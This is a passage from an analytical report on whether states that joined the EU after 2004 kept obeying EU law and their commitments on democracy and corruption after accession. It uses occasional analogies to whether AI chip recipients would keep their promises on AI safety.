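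## Did new members keep obeying EU law after they joined?

The EU's thirteen newest members joined between 13 and 22 years ago. The external incentives model implied that, once they had the reward of membership, they would become less diligent in applying ordinary EU law, which covers such things as product safety, water quality and equal treatment at work. By the usual measure, most of them did not, and for several years they broke the rules less often than the older members.

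### The first years of membership

In 2008 Sedelmeier examined the new members' first four years and found that virtually all of them had outperformed virtually all the old members. He later counted the Commission's decisions from 2005 to 2010 and found much the same result. The Czech Republic and Poland lagged behind the other newcomers but still did better than the average old member. He left out 2004 because proceedings take time to reach a reasoned opinion, so including that year would have made states that had only just joined look better than they were.

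Several things should have made compliance harder for the new members. They had weak civil services, and they were poorer, so the same rules were a heavier burden. The post-communist states also had to fit rules designed for market economies onto the remains of planned ones. But a new member of any organisation has a reason to show that others can trust it, so a few years of good compliance might prove little about the long run.

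Infringement figures also cannot show whether a state's compliance fell when it joined, because the Commission can bring proceedings only against members. Researchers therefore compare new members with old ones, but a state's compliance could fall considerably after accession and still look better than Italy's. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier acknowledged that it was unclear how bad new members' record would have to be to confirm their model. The comparison of equality law in four new members, described earlier, covered the periods before and after accession and found no significant change, but it concerned only one area of law.

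### How researchers count violations

In *Larger and more law abiding?*, Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017) made the longest comparison, following every state that joined between 1973 and 2007. They used the Berlin infringement database, which holds more than 12,000 cases in which the Commission sent a reasoned opinion. The database covers 1978 to 2012, and they extended it to 2015.

The database exists partly because the Commission's published figures were unreliable. In *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel (2021) writes that she spent two years coding cases by hand from the annual reports and found that they did not add up to the totals in the same reports. When she said she would use her own figures, Commission officials offered her their internal data.

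Börzel and Sedelmeier counted reasoned opinions because many of the letters that open proceedings concern problems the two sides soon settle informally, and only the most contentious disputes reach the Court.

Raw counts of reasoned opinions are hard to compare across decades because the number of EU laws a state could break grew more than tenfold between 1978 and 2010, and the Commission changed how it pursued cases. Börzel and Sedelmeier therefore divided each newcomer's count by the median for the old members in the same year. For example, if the median old member received 40 and a newcomer received 30, the newcomer would score 0.75. They used the median because a few states, especially Italy, received so many reasoned opinions that they would have distorted an average.

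The measure still misses violations that the Commission never hears about. The Commission relies heavily on complaints from citizens, companies and campaigners, particularly when a state has passed the right law but does not apply it. It also chooses which suspected violations to pursue, though Börzel and Sedelmeier found no evidence that these choices systematically favour particular states.

### Southern and eastern Europe compared

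The EU had enlarged three times before it admitted the eastern states, but in those rounds entry depended far less on adopting EU law in advance. The table compares the four rounds over roughly the first ten years of membership.

| Joined | New members | Wealth and administration | Public support for membership | Violations compared with old members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Britain, Denmark, Ireland | Mostly strong | Low, except in Ireland | Fewer |
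| 1981 and 1986 | Greece, Portugal, Spain | Weak | High | More |
| 1995 | Austria, Finland, Sweden | Strong | Mostly low | Fewer |
| 2004 and 2007 | Ten post-communist states, Cyprus, Malta | Weak | High | Fewer |

The southern states complied well at first but had fallen behind the old members by their fourth year. By the sixth year they were receiving more than twice as many reasoned opinions as the old members. The number later fell but stayed clearly above the old members' level.

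Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had some of the best compliance records in the EU, although most theories of compliance would have predicted that the eastern states would do as badly as the southern ones. Like the southern states, the post-communist ones had inefficient administrations, corruption, a legacy of authoritarian rule and weakly organised interest groups, and they were even poorer. The Czech Republic improved markedly after 2010, while Poland became one of the laggards. Poland is by far the largest of the eastern members, which fits the theory that powerful states worry less about their reputation.

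The 1973 and 1995 enlargements show that rich, well-run states can comply well without strict conditions. Strict conditions might explain how the eastern states complied well without those advantages.

### What the statistical models found

Börzel and Sedelmeier tested this with regressions, which estimate how much one factor matters while holding others constant. Each observation was one new member in one year, from its second year of membership to its tenth. In simplified form, the model was

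violations = a + b<sub>1</sub> × voting power + b<sub>2</sub> × wealth + b<sub>3</sub> × support for the EU + c × E

E is 1 if the state faced conditionality before joining and 0 otherwise. A negative c would mean that states that had faced conditionality committed fewer violations than expected from their other characteristics. Because rich states also tend to have good administrations, Börzel and Sedelmeier ran each model once with wealth and once with a score for bureaucratic quality instead. They also measured violations in three ways. The table gives the results for c.

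| Measure of reasoned opinions | With wealth in the model | With bureaucratic quality in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the median old member | Not significant | Not significant |
| Relative to the mean of all members | Weakly significant | Not significant |
| Absolute number | Significant | More strongly significant |

Börzel and Sedelmeier call their evidence preliminary, which is fair because the result depends on the measure used. It is clearest in absolute numbers, which they had warned against comparing across periods, and it disappears with the measure they had used to compare the four rounds.

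Timing may account for part of the difference. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, calculated that the Commission opened 67% fewer proceedings in 2018 than in 2004, the year of the first eastern accessions. The eastern states' first decade of membership therefore fell in a period when cases were declining for every member. A model of absolute case numbers could overstate the effect of conditionality unless it fully adjusts for this decline.

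A more basic weakness is that the indicator E only separates the eastern round from the others, so c captures every difference between them that the model leaves out. One such difference is exposure to fines. The Court gained the power to fine members only under the Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in November 1993, almost thirteen years after Greece joined and nearly eight years after Spain and Portugal did. The eastern states could be fined from the day they joined.

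Suppose the eastern states committed 30% fewer violations than expected given their wealth, size and attitudes. The estimate would be the same whether conditionality accounted for all of the 30%, or for only 10%, with the threat of fines accounting for the other 20%. Comparing new and old members in the same year removes the effect of fines only if fines deter both groups equally, and they may deter poor states more than rich ones.

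More years of data on the same countries would not solve this, because the EU changed its approach only once, between one set of states and the next. Börzel and Sedelmeier accept in a note that the regressions cannot distinguish conditionality from anything else peculiar to the eastern round. Their case therefore also rests on evidence of how conditions could have lasting effects, such as the specialised offices and the habits of officials discussed earlier. A sharper test might compare laws that the EU checked closely before accession with laws that it let pass, in the same state and the same years.

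### Grace periods, exemptions and selection

The Commission may be lenient with new members while they settle in, and the members may make a special effort while they feel watched. Either would produce a good early record that soon fades. The southern round shows signs of this in its first few years, and the 1995 round shows fainter ones. After those years, each group's record stayed fairly stable, in some cases for decades. The eastern states' relative position worsened somewhat at the end of the data, in 2015, mainly because the other members had improved.

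New members may also have had fewer rules to break, because accession treaties can temporarily exempt them from some laws. Exemptions rose sharply in all four rounds except the southern one, which seems consistent with this explanation. However, the eastern round increased the share of laws with exemptions by considerably less than the 1973 and 1995 rounds did. Many of its exemptions also protected the old members, for instance by letting them keep their labour markets closed to eastern workers for some years, which did not make it easier for new members such as Poland to obey EU law.

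Selection is harder to rule out. The eastern states may have complied because they were keen on the EU, and might have done so without any conditions. But enthusiasm alone is a poor explanation, because the southern states were keen too. In two of the three regressions, higher public support for membership was associated with more violations. Börzel later found a similar pattern among the fifteen older members, where states with more public opposition to the EU broke its law less. This may be because people whose own government works badly hope the EU will make up for it.

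The EU also chose which states joined, admitting those that had met its conditions and keeping others waiting, so the new members exclude the governments least willing or able to comply. Conditionality may have worked partly as a filter, picking out states that would have obeyed EU law anyway. A filter might satisfy a supplier of AI chips, since its customers would still be reliable, but it would not improve the states that fail it, and those may be the ones whose AI projects worry the supplier most.

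### Law on paper and law in practice

A low count of reasoned opinions could also mean that new members adopted EU law promptly and then ignored it. Gerda Falkner and colleagues reached roughly this conclusion in 2008 after studying social policy directives, which are EU laws that each state must write into its national law. They called this pattern a "world of dead letters".

The infringement figures would only partly show this, because a worker in a country with weak unions and few campaigners may never learn that an employer is breaking EU law, let alone complain to the European Commission.

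Later studies suggest that rules adopted on paper but not applied are common in social policy, but not across EU law as a whole. According to Börzel and Sedelmeier, Toshkov examined electronic communications, consumer protection and animal welfare in 2012, and found that problems with applying the law were no greater in Central and Eastern Europe than elsewhere. He saw no evidence that governments had "mindlessly copied and forgotten" EU rules. In 2017 Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama compared the practical application of 24 directives on the internal market, the environment, social policy, and justice and home affairs. Social policy was the only one of these areas where the gap between law and practice was wider in the new members than in the old.

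Both sides may therefore be right about the laws they studied. Rules on equality at work are hard to enforce in any country, because violations happen inside thousands of workplaces and the victims must usually come forward. The post-communist states also had particularly weak labour inspectorates and similar bodies. Rules on telephone networks are easier to enforce, because they apply to a few large companies whose competitors watch them closely.

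Neither side's evidence is complete. The more favourable studies depend on evaluation reports of uneven quality and cover few areas. Still, a law on reporting AI incidents would resemble the EU's rules on workplace equality more than its rules on telephone networks if only the company and its employees could tell that an incident had occurred. A supplier would then have good reason to doubt a promise of such a law.

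### The record up to 2026

The European Commission counted 664 open single-market cases on 1 December 2025, excluding those about late adoption of directives. The thirteen states that joined from 2004 onwards had an average of 22 cases each and a median of 18. The fourteen older members had an average and a median of 27, but that group no longer included Britain, which had been one of the better compliers.

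Much of this lead seems to reflect size, since larger countries tend to have more cases and most of the newer members are small. Among states with roughly four to six million people, the newer members Croatia and Slovakia had 18 and 28 cases, while the older members had 9 (Finland), 13 (Denmark) and 21 (Ireland). Among those with nine to twelve million, Hungary had 41 and the Czech Republic 25, while the five older members ranged from 20 in Sweden to 35 in Greece.

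In their first years, almost every new member complied with EU law better than almost every old member. By 2025, the newer members' records looked much more like those of the old members. The size of the change is uncertain because one set of figures counts open cases and the other counts reasoned opinions. A dispute that lasts ten years stays in the count of open cases throughout but produces only one reasoned opinion. If the newer members' compliance did worsen relative to the old members', it did so gradually and ended at about the same level.

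The newer members also differ widely from one another. Latvia had 8 open cases, the fewest in the EU, and Lithuania had 10. Hungary and Poland had more than any other state except Spain and Italy. Nine members had performed at or above the EU average throughout the previous ten years, and six of them had joined since 2004: Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia.

Croatia joined in 2013, too late for most of the academic studies. It has had more above-average results since 2015 than any other member. But in April 2026 the Commission sent reasoned opinions to Croatia, Poland and Portugal because they had not yet reported the national measures needed to apply new electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU countries face legal action over delays in renewable energy transposition*.

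How well a member adopts new EU laws shows whether it has kept up its effort. In December 2025 the European Commission named nine states that were late in writing many single-market directives into national law and often did so incorrectly. Three of them (Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland) had joined since 2004, and the other six were older members. Hungary had the highest share of incorrectly adopted directives in the EU. Croatia and Slovakia had improved from below average to above average within a year.

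### The fines that remain after entry

Members can still be fined, so their good record on ordinary EU law is evidence that states comply when the threat is weaker, not when it is gone. It is less useful for predicting how a state would behave if it held a copy of a model's weights and no court could fine it for misusing them.

The Commission regularly asks the Court to fine member states. In 2023 it referred 82 cases to the Court and asked for financial penalties in 45 of them, the most in a decade, according to DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people*. Bonini's (2026) *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases* reports that the Commission opened 552 new cases that year and made 71 referrals, 20 of them with a request for fines. The 71 referrals concerned 21 of the 27 members.

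But enforcement is slow. In single-market cases, members took an average of 64 months to comply with a Court ruling, against a target of 18. Only Malta, Poland and Slovakia, which all joined in 2004, met the target. Companies and citizens can also rely on EU law in their own national courts. The EU scholar Hofmann notes that such cases have increased strongly, while the number of Court judgments in infringement proceedings has fallen to levels last seen in the 1980s.

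The European Commission said in October 2025 that it resolved 95% of cases before referring them to the Court. Governments may be giving way because they fear a fine, or the Commission may be settling for too little. Kelemen and Pavone lean towards the second explanation. They concluded from about two dozen interviews with EU officials that the Commission's leaders began holding back on enforcement in the mid-2000s because they feared losing governments' support for new legislation. Many complaints now go first to a confidential dialogue with the government concerned, a procedure that the leadership introduced despite objections from its civil servants.

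Kelemen and Pavone found that the Commission had relaxed enforcement against all members, whichever party was in power. This weakens any claim that members obey EU law more than they used to. It weakens the comparison between new and old members less, because enforcement was relaxed for both.

Outside scrutiny has also become harder. The European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026) criticised the Commission for pursuing cases selectively, without clear criteria, and for publishing no annual report on the application of EU law for 2024, the first gap since 1983. Infringement cases are the EU's main threat against members that break ordinary EU law, and researchers' main measure of how often members break it. When the Commission opens fewer cases, members have less reason to comply, and their record appears to improve.

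## Did commitments on democracy and corruption last after accession?

The EU's political conditions restricted the candidate governments themselves, whereas rules on toy safety or telephone networks mostly restrict companies. Independent courts and anti-corruption prosecutors can stop ministers from doing what they want and sometimes send them to prison. The EU also had few ways to enforce these conditions once a state had joined. Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019), in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, point out that fighting corruption and protecting minorities were conditions of entry but had no basis in EU law, so the EU could not impose material penalties on a member that neglected them. For democracy it had Article 7, which one friendly government could block. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the EU also applied its political conditions without precise benchmarks,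 which led to disputes about when a candidate was ready.

On the external incentives model, these commitments should have been the first to lapse. For several years they mostly held.

### The first four years

The main early study, *Why no backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010), followed 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007 and compared those that had a credible prospect of membership with those that had none. The table shows the average yearly change in six of its measures of democracy and the quality of government. The first measure comes from Freedom House and the other five from the World Bank. A positive number is an improvement.

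| Measure | Candidates before joining | New members, 2004–07 | Non-candidates, 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political rights and civil liberties | +0.049 | +0.176 | 0.000 |
| Voice and accountability | +0.021 | −0.022 | +0.016 |
| Political stability | +0.048 | −0.045 | +0.056 |
| Government effectiveness | +0.036 | −0.008 | +0.011 |
| Rule of law | +0.008 | −0.002 | +0.015 |
| Control of corruption | +0.021 | −0.020 | +0.013 |

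On these averages, the new members slipped a little on every World Bank measure while the non-candidates improved a little. Only the fall in political stability was large enough to stand out. The new members' one clear gain, in political rights and civil liberties, is doubtful evidence of improvement, because Freedom House raised almost every new member's score in the year the country joined, apparently just because it had joined.

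Levitz and Pop-Eleches then ran regressions that controlled for each country's history and its score the year before. With these controls, the new members did significantly better than the non-candidates on four of the eight measures, including control of corruption, and significantly worse on none. Reform had slowed since accession but had not reversed, a pattern they called "coasting along".

The regressions give a more favourable result than the averages partly because countries with high scores tend to slip back. For control of corruption, each extra point on the scale lowered the expected change in the following year by about a quarter of a point. A new member whose score fell slightly could therefore still be doing better than expected. This is a fair way to estimate the EU's effect, but a supplier that wants a safety rule to stay in force needs to know whether the rule weakened at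 all.

The EU also chose as candidates the countries most likely to reform. When Levitz and Pop-Eleches adjusted for this, the effect of conditionality before accession became much weaker, especially on the quality of government, but they still found no general backsliding. They suggest there may have been little backlash because the EU had not pushed the candidates far beyond what they would have done anyway.

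### Money, trade and travel

Levitz and Pop-Eleches also argued that membership had replaced the old kind of influence with new ones. Countries that received more aid from the Commission made faster progress on democracy and government effectiveness, though not on corruption. Those that traded more with the EU, or whose citizens travelled abroad more, made faster progress against corruption.

Levitz and Pop-Eleches used a July 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians to see why travel might matter. People who had worked or travelled in the West, or whose relatives had, were less satisfied than others with the government's efforts against corruption and more likely to contact politicians, protest or strike. They were no more likely to think officials were corrupt, so travel seems to have raised their expectations. However, Levitz and Pop-Eleches had no data on the same people before and after they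 went abroad.

Officials said that governments also feared embarrassment. Other Europeans mocked Poland's "silly government" under the Kaczyński brothers, and in the 2007 election, which the government lost, about 80% of Polish voters in Britain opposed it, according to Pavol Demeš of the German Marshall Fund.

Later events count against this explanation. Hungarians and Poles kept trading with the EU, travelling in it and receiving its money after 2007, yet their countries had the worst democratic declines of any new members. *Europe's other democratic deficit* argues that EU money can even help such governments survive, because they can use it to reward supporters while they weaken the courts. Levitz and Pop-Eleches limited their conclusion to the period before the economic crisis that began in late 2008, and said it was too early to tell what effect the crisis would have.

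### Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and a small ally won about 53% of the vote in Hungary. The electoral system turned this into two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution on their own. The new majority took control of nominations to the Constitutional Court and restricted the court's power to review tax and budget laws. It created a media regulator and chose all its members. In 2011 it passed a new constitution without opposition votes and redrew the electoral districts.

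The government lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in 2012, but it treated the case as age discrimination at work, an area where EU law was clear. By then the government had filled many of the posts.

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. It lacked the seats to amend the constitution, so it bypassed constitutional rules instead. The president refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and the government declined to publish some of the tribunal's rulings. In 2017 parliament gave itself the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges. It also lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, but reversed the change in late 2018 after the Court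 of Justice ordered Poland to suspend it.

The V-Dem Institute, which rates democracies using the judgements of country experts, classed Hungary and Poland as liberal democracies when they joined the EU. Before Hungary's 2026 election, it classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, meaning that the country held multiparty elections but they were not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Poland had fallen less far, to an electoral democracy, and V-Dem described it as having been in decline "until recently", according to IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*. The Czech Republic and the three Baltic states, which joined on the same day after meeting the same conditions, were still liberal democracies.

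### Corruption

Backsliding on corruption after accession was more widespread. Kartal (2014), in *Accounting for the bad apples*, compared countries in Central and Eastern Europe that applied to join the EU with countries that did not, from 1995 to 2012. The applicants' control of corruption improved considerably before they joined and weakened significantly afterwards. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Did EU Anticorruption Conditionality Work, and When Did It Fail?*, some of the twelve applicants lost almost all their earlier gains, while others kept more.

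In the early averages, control of corruption improved by 0.021 a year among candidates and worsened by 0.020 a year among new members. A decline that small is hardly noticeable over three or four years. *Promoting Corruption Control in Post-Communist Europe after EU Accession* (Kartal, 2017) later added five more years of data, extending the analysis to 27 countries and to 2016. It found substantial reversals in the vast majority of the new members, which fits the early averages better than it fits the title *Why no backsliding?*

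Alfano, Capasso and Goel (2020), in *EU Accession*, studied 38 countries from 1995 to 2012 and reached a similar result with a different measure, a six-point index based on expert ratings. Corruption in the new members was 0.7 to 0.8 points worse after they joined, a little over half a standard deviation in the sample. While countries were negotiating, it was 0.4 to 0.9 points better than otherwise expected.

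These numbers probably overstate the effect of joining. In another of their tests, the index also worsened by about 0.8 points after 2002 in the comparison countries, as much as the supposed effect of accession. The regressions on membership do not appear to adjust for this general trend, so the estimates may include a decline that was happening across the continent. Kartal's *Corruption, State Capture, and Populism in the European Union* also finds that corruption has spread since the early 2000s in long-established democracies in Western and Southern Europe.

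Alfano and colleagues think corruption rose because EU membership brings more regulation, which gives officials more opportunities to demand bribes, and not because the EU lost leverage. This is hard to reconcile with the timing, because candidates had to write the acquis into national law before they joined, when corruption was falling relative to other countries. The larger flow of EU money after accession seems a more plausible source of new opportunities.

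There is some clearer evidence from individual countries that leverage mattered. *The Changing Faces of Europeanisation* (Beblavý and Sičáková-Beblavá, 2014) found that the EU had almost no influence on corruption in Slovakia before 1999 and a strong beneficial influence from then until 2004. The Commission recommended opening accession talks with Slovakia in October 1999, but the country had also elected a more reform-minded government the year before, which may explain some of the change. Martin-Russu describes an abrupt change in Romania, which fought corruption vigorously before it joined and then gradually weakened the reforms it had adopted.

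The timing of the EU's demands also seems to have mattered. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, the EU refused to give Poland an entry date until the country had reformed public procurement and extended its laws against bribery. Bulgaria got a target date first and promised to make its reforms later. By late 2006 EU experts called Bulgaria's efforts "a total mess", but the EU admitted the country on schedule because postponing had become too politically awkward.

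Whether anti-corruption measures lasted after accession depended largely on who was responsible for enforcing them. Hungary passed a broad anti-corruption law, the Glass Pockets Act, in 2003. After accession, the prime minister who had championed it left office, and the body in charge of it shrank to a few civil servants in the Ministry of Justice. Slovakia never fully applied a law on publishing state contracts because businesses opposed it. In Latvia, by contrast, the EU had pressed for a specialised agency, the Corruption Prevention and Combating Bureau, which kept producing significant results despite politicians' attempts to weaken it. These are a few selected cases, but they agree with the earlier finding on equality bodies that an institution with its own powers is harder to remove than a promise to enforce a law.

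### Minority protection

Kartal found in *Why the EU should work with opposition parties to avoid democratic backsliding* that new members in Central and Eastern Europe generally became worse at controlling corruption after they joined. There was no similar deterioration in the protection of ethnic minorities, even though it also lacked a firm basis in EU law and was unpopular with many voters.

Kartal attributes the difference to political parties. Before accession the EU was popular, so opposition parties could win votes by attacking the government for failing to meet the EU's demands. After accession, public support for the EU fell and these parties lost interest in its anti-corruption agenda. Minority rights had more dependable defenders because conditionality had strengthened parties that represented minorities, such as the Hungarians in Romania and Slovakia and the Turks in Bulgaria.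 These parties would have campaigned for minority rights even if voters disliked the EU.

This is good evidence for lock-in through groups that would lose from repeal, which was one of the weaker parts of that view. It suggests that a rule lasts longer if it benefits an organised group with seats in parliament than if it benefits everyone slightly. Most AI safety rules benefit everyone slightly, since the people a model might harm usually do not know that they are the ones at risk.

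Still, minority parties existed before the EU made its demands, and several joined governing coalitions, so their own bargaining power may explain much of the result. Minority protection also covers very different rules. *It ain't over when it's over* (Schwellnus, Balázs and Mikalayeva, 2009) traced these rules in four countries from 1997 to 2008, separating non-discrimination, language, education, citizenship and the integration of Roma. A general score can stay level while protection in one of these areas weakens. Since 2022, for example, Latvia and Estonia have passed laws to end teaching in Russian in their state schools.

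### Was the loss of leverage to blame?

If the prospect of membership had been the only thing restraining governments, they should have started to undo their democratic reforms in 2004, when they joined, or earlier, once they knew their entry date. Hungary's government started six years after accession, and Poland's started after eleven. Until then, governments in both countries must have been either unwilling or unable to undo the reforms.

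Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) first came to power in 2005, a year after accession, when the EU could no longer threaten to keep Poland out. It led an unstable coalition, did limited damage to the country's institutions, and lost office in 2007. It returned in 2015 with a majority of its own and moved against the Constitutional Tribunal within weeks. Between 2005 and 2015, the EU's leverage had changed much less than the party's strength in parliament.

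Orbán was first prime minister from 1998 to 2002, while Hungary was negotiating its entry to the EU, and he did not dismantle the courts then. By 2010 the EU could no longer shut Hungary out, but he had also gained a two-thirds majority in parliament, so either change could explain why he acted differently.

The long delay therefore counts against the idea that leverage alone kept governments to their commitments. Leverage may still have been important, but its loss may have mattered only when a government wanted to break those commitments. In 1997, for example, the EU left Slovakia out of the first group invited to negotiate membership because of how its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was treating his opponents. Slovak voters removed him from power the next year. The EU could not make a comparable threat against Orbán in 2010 because Hungary was already a member.

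Rare events also take time to appear. Two of the ten post-communist states that joined in 2004 and 2007 had elected a government both willing and able to dismantle the checks on its power by 2015, which works out at roughly a 2% chance per state per year. Between 2004 and 2007 these states had been members for only 34 years in total (eight states for four years and two for one). If the risk was 2% from the start, the chance of seeing no such government in that period was

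0.98<sup>34</sup> ≈ 0.5

The calculation is crude because it treats every state and year alike, but it suggests that Levitz and Pop-Eleches had about an even chance of finding no serious case even if accession had left every new member at risk of one. A chip supplier that checked ten recipients for four years and found nothing wrong would have the same problem.

### Other explanations

The financial crisis probably helps to explain why Orbán won by so much in 2010, but not why democracy declined in some new members and survived in others. Hungary needed an international rescue loan in 2008, and the governing Socialists, whose prime minister had already admitted lying about the economy, collapsed at the next election. But in 2009 Poland avoided recession, while Latvia's economy shrank by more than a tenth. Poland still elected PiS six years later, and Latvia remained a liberal democracy.

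Democracy has also declined in many places that the EU never tried to change. Nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”*. The V-Dem Institute calculated that the United States' score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in a single year, dropping it from 20th to 51st worldwide. Since such a decline can happen in a country that created its own institutions more than two centuries ago, Hungary's decline does not prove that institutions adopted under outside pressure are especially fragile.

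However, a worldwide trend cannot explain why some new members resisted it. *The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries* compared 18 countries using V-Dem's data and found marked backsliding in only four, the member states Hungary and Poland and two countries that have never joined, Serbia and Turkey. The EU had little influence over Hungary and Poland because they were already members, and little over Serbia and Turkey because its promise of membership had lost credibility. But it had equally little influence over other new members where democracy declined much less. The EU's weak influence seems to have made backsliding possible in many countries, while domestic politics decided where it happened.

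The EU also chose not to use some of the influence it still had. *Europe’s other democratic deficit* argues that party politics best explains why it tolerated Orbán for so long and responded somewhat more firmly to Poland. Fidesz sat with the largest group in the European Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party, until 2021, and its allies there had reasons to protect it. PiS had no such protection. On corruption, the Commission published a report on all members in 2014 and then dropped it after a single edition under pressure from governments, according to Good Authority's *Can the EU slow the corruption wave in Europe?*

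The accession process itself may have done some of the damage. *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe* (Meyerrose 2024) discusses how the EU's efforts to promote democracy may have had adverse effects. For example, the fast-track procedures that candidates used to adopt the acquis may have given ministers years of practice in governing without much scrutiny. If so, getting a state to adopt a long list of AI safety laws quickly could do similar harm. But the Baltic states went through the same process without backsliding, so it cannot have been enough to cause backsliding on its own.

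### Poland after 2023 and Hungary after 2026

Voters eventually removed both governments. In Poland, a coalition led by Donald Tusk won a majority in October 2023 and set out to restore the independence of the courts. It lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto by the president, Andrzej Duda, who was an ally of PiS. Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also backed, won the presidential election in 2025. The government could replace ministers and prosecutors, but it struggled to change PiS's laws on the courts.

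Hungary has moved much faster. Péter Magyar's party Tisza defeated Orbán in a landslide in April 2026, and Magyar took office on 9 May with enough seats to change the constitution, as Orbán had in 2010. By August he had used this majority to start dismantling the institutions that supported Orbán's system, according to OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026). Euronews' *How Péter Magyar dismantled Viktor Orbán's built-to-last regime* (2026) described that system, which was designed to last, as "gone in months". Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, judged that the government was rebuilding democracy with energy and conviction, despite occasional stumbles.

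Others were more cautious. Scheppele (2026) argued in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that undoing the damage would be harder than winning the election, partly because Orbán had left traps for his successor. Many Hungarians supported the changes, but Hanson (2026) reported in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* that analysts warned of a possible backlash. Using a two-thirds majority to replace opponents' appointees may restore independent institutions, but it also shows the next government with such a majority how to do the same. The European Parliament reviewed the changes only on 24 November, according to Tageblatt's *Ungarn ein halbes Jahr nach den Wahlen* (2026), and it is too early to know whether they will last.

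The two recoveries complicate the case for lock-in. Poland's constitution slowed PiS and later Tusk, while Hungary's did little to slow either Orbán or Magyar. Veto players can likewise protect a safety institute from a hostile government, but if that government gets its own people into the right offices first, the same veto players make the damage hard to undo.

The EU may deserve some credit for the recoveries, since it had been withholding money from both countries before the elections. But the recoveries came after eight years of PiS government and sixteen of Orbán's. After such a gap, a country can appoint independent judges again and reopen some of the cases that the previous judges decided badly. If a country stopped testing AI models for that long, a new government could reopen its testing institute, but it could not recall model weights that had spread in the meantime.

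## What happened when the EU could still withhold money or trade preferences

After a state joined, the EU could still criticise it publicly, vote to suspend its rights or withhold EU funds. It could also raise tariffs on countries that had never joined. If leverage works better when it continues after entry, governments should have complied most where they still had the most to lose. The record only partly supports this. Losing money influenced governments more than criticism did, but leaders who saw a reform as a threat to their own power mostly gave up the money rather than reform.

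### Monitoring Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania joined in January 2007 before they had finished reforming their courts or brought corruption under control. The EU therefore kept checking them under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM), which it closed only in September 2023. The Commission gave Bulgaria six benchmarks and Romania four. Bulgaria's included amending its constitution to remove any doubt about the independence of its judges, and investigating organised crime and corruption among senior officials. Romania's included setting up an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest. In the first years, the Commission reported on both countries every six months.

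The mechanism had one penalty of its own. Until the end of 2009, the Commission could let other members refuse to recognise Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, such as arrest warrants. It never did. *Post-Accession Conditionality* (Gateva, 2010) explains why, drawing on more than 80 interviews, mostly with EU and national officials. The penalty would have hampered police cooperation, and the two governments would have lost only prestige. One official called it "a Mickey Mouse clause". Using it would also have embarrassed the Commission by suggesting that the EU had admitted both countries too early.

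Gateva compared the EU's conditions, monitoring and incentives before and after accession. The conditions had become more precise and the reports more frequent, so neither could explain why reform was so slow. The incentives had changed much more. Before entry, the EU could delay candidate status, the opening of talks, the closing of each negotiating chapter and membership. Afterwards it could offer only money, most of which it had already promised.

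In 2008 the Commission suspended more than €500 million of Bulgaria's EU funds over suspected fraud and weak controls, and Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of it. Romania had €142 million in farm payments suspended. One official told Gateva that the cuts had strongly motivated the Bulgarian government, and the Commission praised the country's new reform momentum from July 2009. But Bulgaria also elected a new government that month, led by a party that had campaigned against corruption. The cuts were also not a penalty for missing the benchmarks. The EU can suspend funds that any member mismanages, but it had no legal power to suspend them over a late court reform.

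Sedelmeier and Lacatus measured how well Romania and Bulgaria followed the Commission's advice on corruption. They scored 600 assessments in the reports from 2007 to 2015, from 0 for no progress to 3 for very good progress. Romania's average had reached a high level by 2015, while Bulgaria's was a little above 1, the score for insufficient progress.

The EU's leverage cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both countries. From 2010 several members refused to admit either country to the Schengen area, where people travel without passport checks, until it made progress on the benchmarks. Sedelmeier and Lacatus think two Romanian institutions explain the difference: a directorate of well-paid, independent anti-corruption prosecutors and the new agency for checking assets. Monitoring helped protect them. In 2010 the agency stopped work for about seven months after the Constitutional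 Court ruled against many of its activities, and parliament tried to limit its powers. After a highly critical report from the Commission, parliament restored the agency, though with a weaker mandate.

These scores measure the Commission's opinion, and the Commission had reason to want its mechanism to look useful. Sedelmeier and Lacatus also found no clear evidence that corruption itself had fallen. Romania's progress remained fragile after 2015. In 2017 a new government decriminalised some abuses of office by emergency decree, then withdrew it within days because of huge street protests. The next year it forced out the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, while the Commission was still monitoring the country.

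### Romania's retreat in 2012

In July 2012 the Romanian prime minister, Victor Ponta, tried to remove the president, Traian Băsescu. The government restricted the Constitutional Court's powers by emergency decree, and its majority in parliament suspended Băsescu and called a referendum on removing him. The government also tried to drop the rule that the result would count only if at least half the electorate voted.

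The Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, gave Ponta a list of eleven demands, including restoring the court's powers and keeping the turnout rule. The government met both of these demands. Almost nine in ten voters then backed Băsescu's removal, but turnout was only about 46%, so the court declared the referendum invalid and Băsescu returned to office. Although the dispute lay largely outside the CVM's benchmarks, the Commission used the mechanism to keep pressing the government, and published an additional report on Romania in 2013 that dealt mainly with the judiciary.

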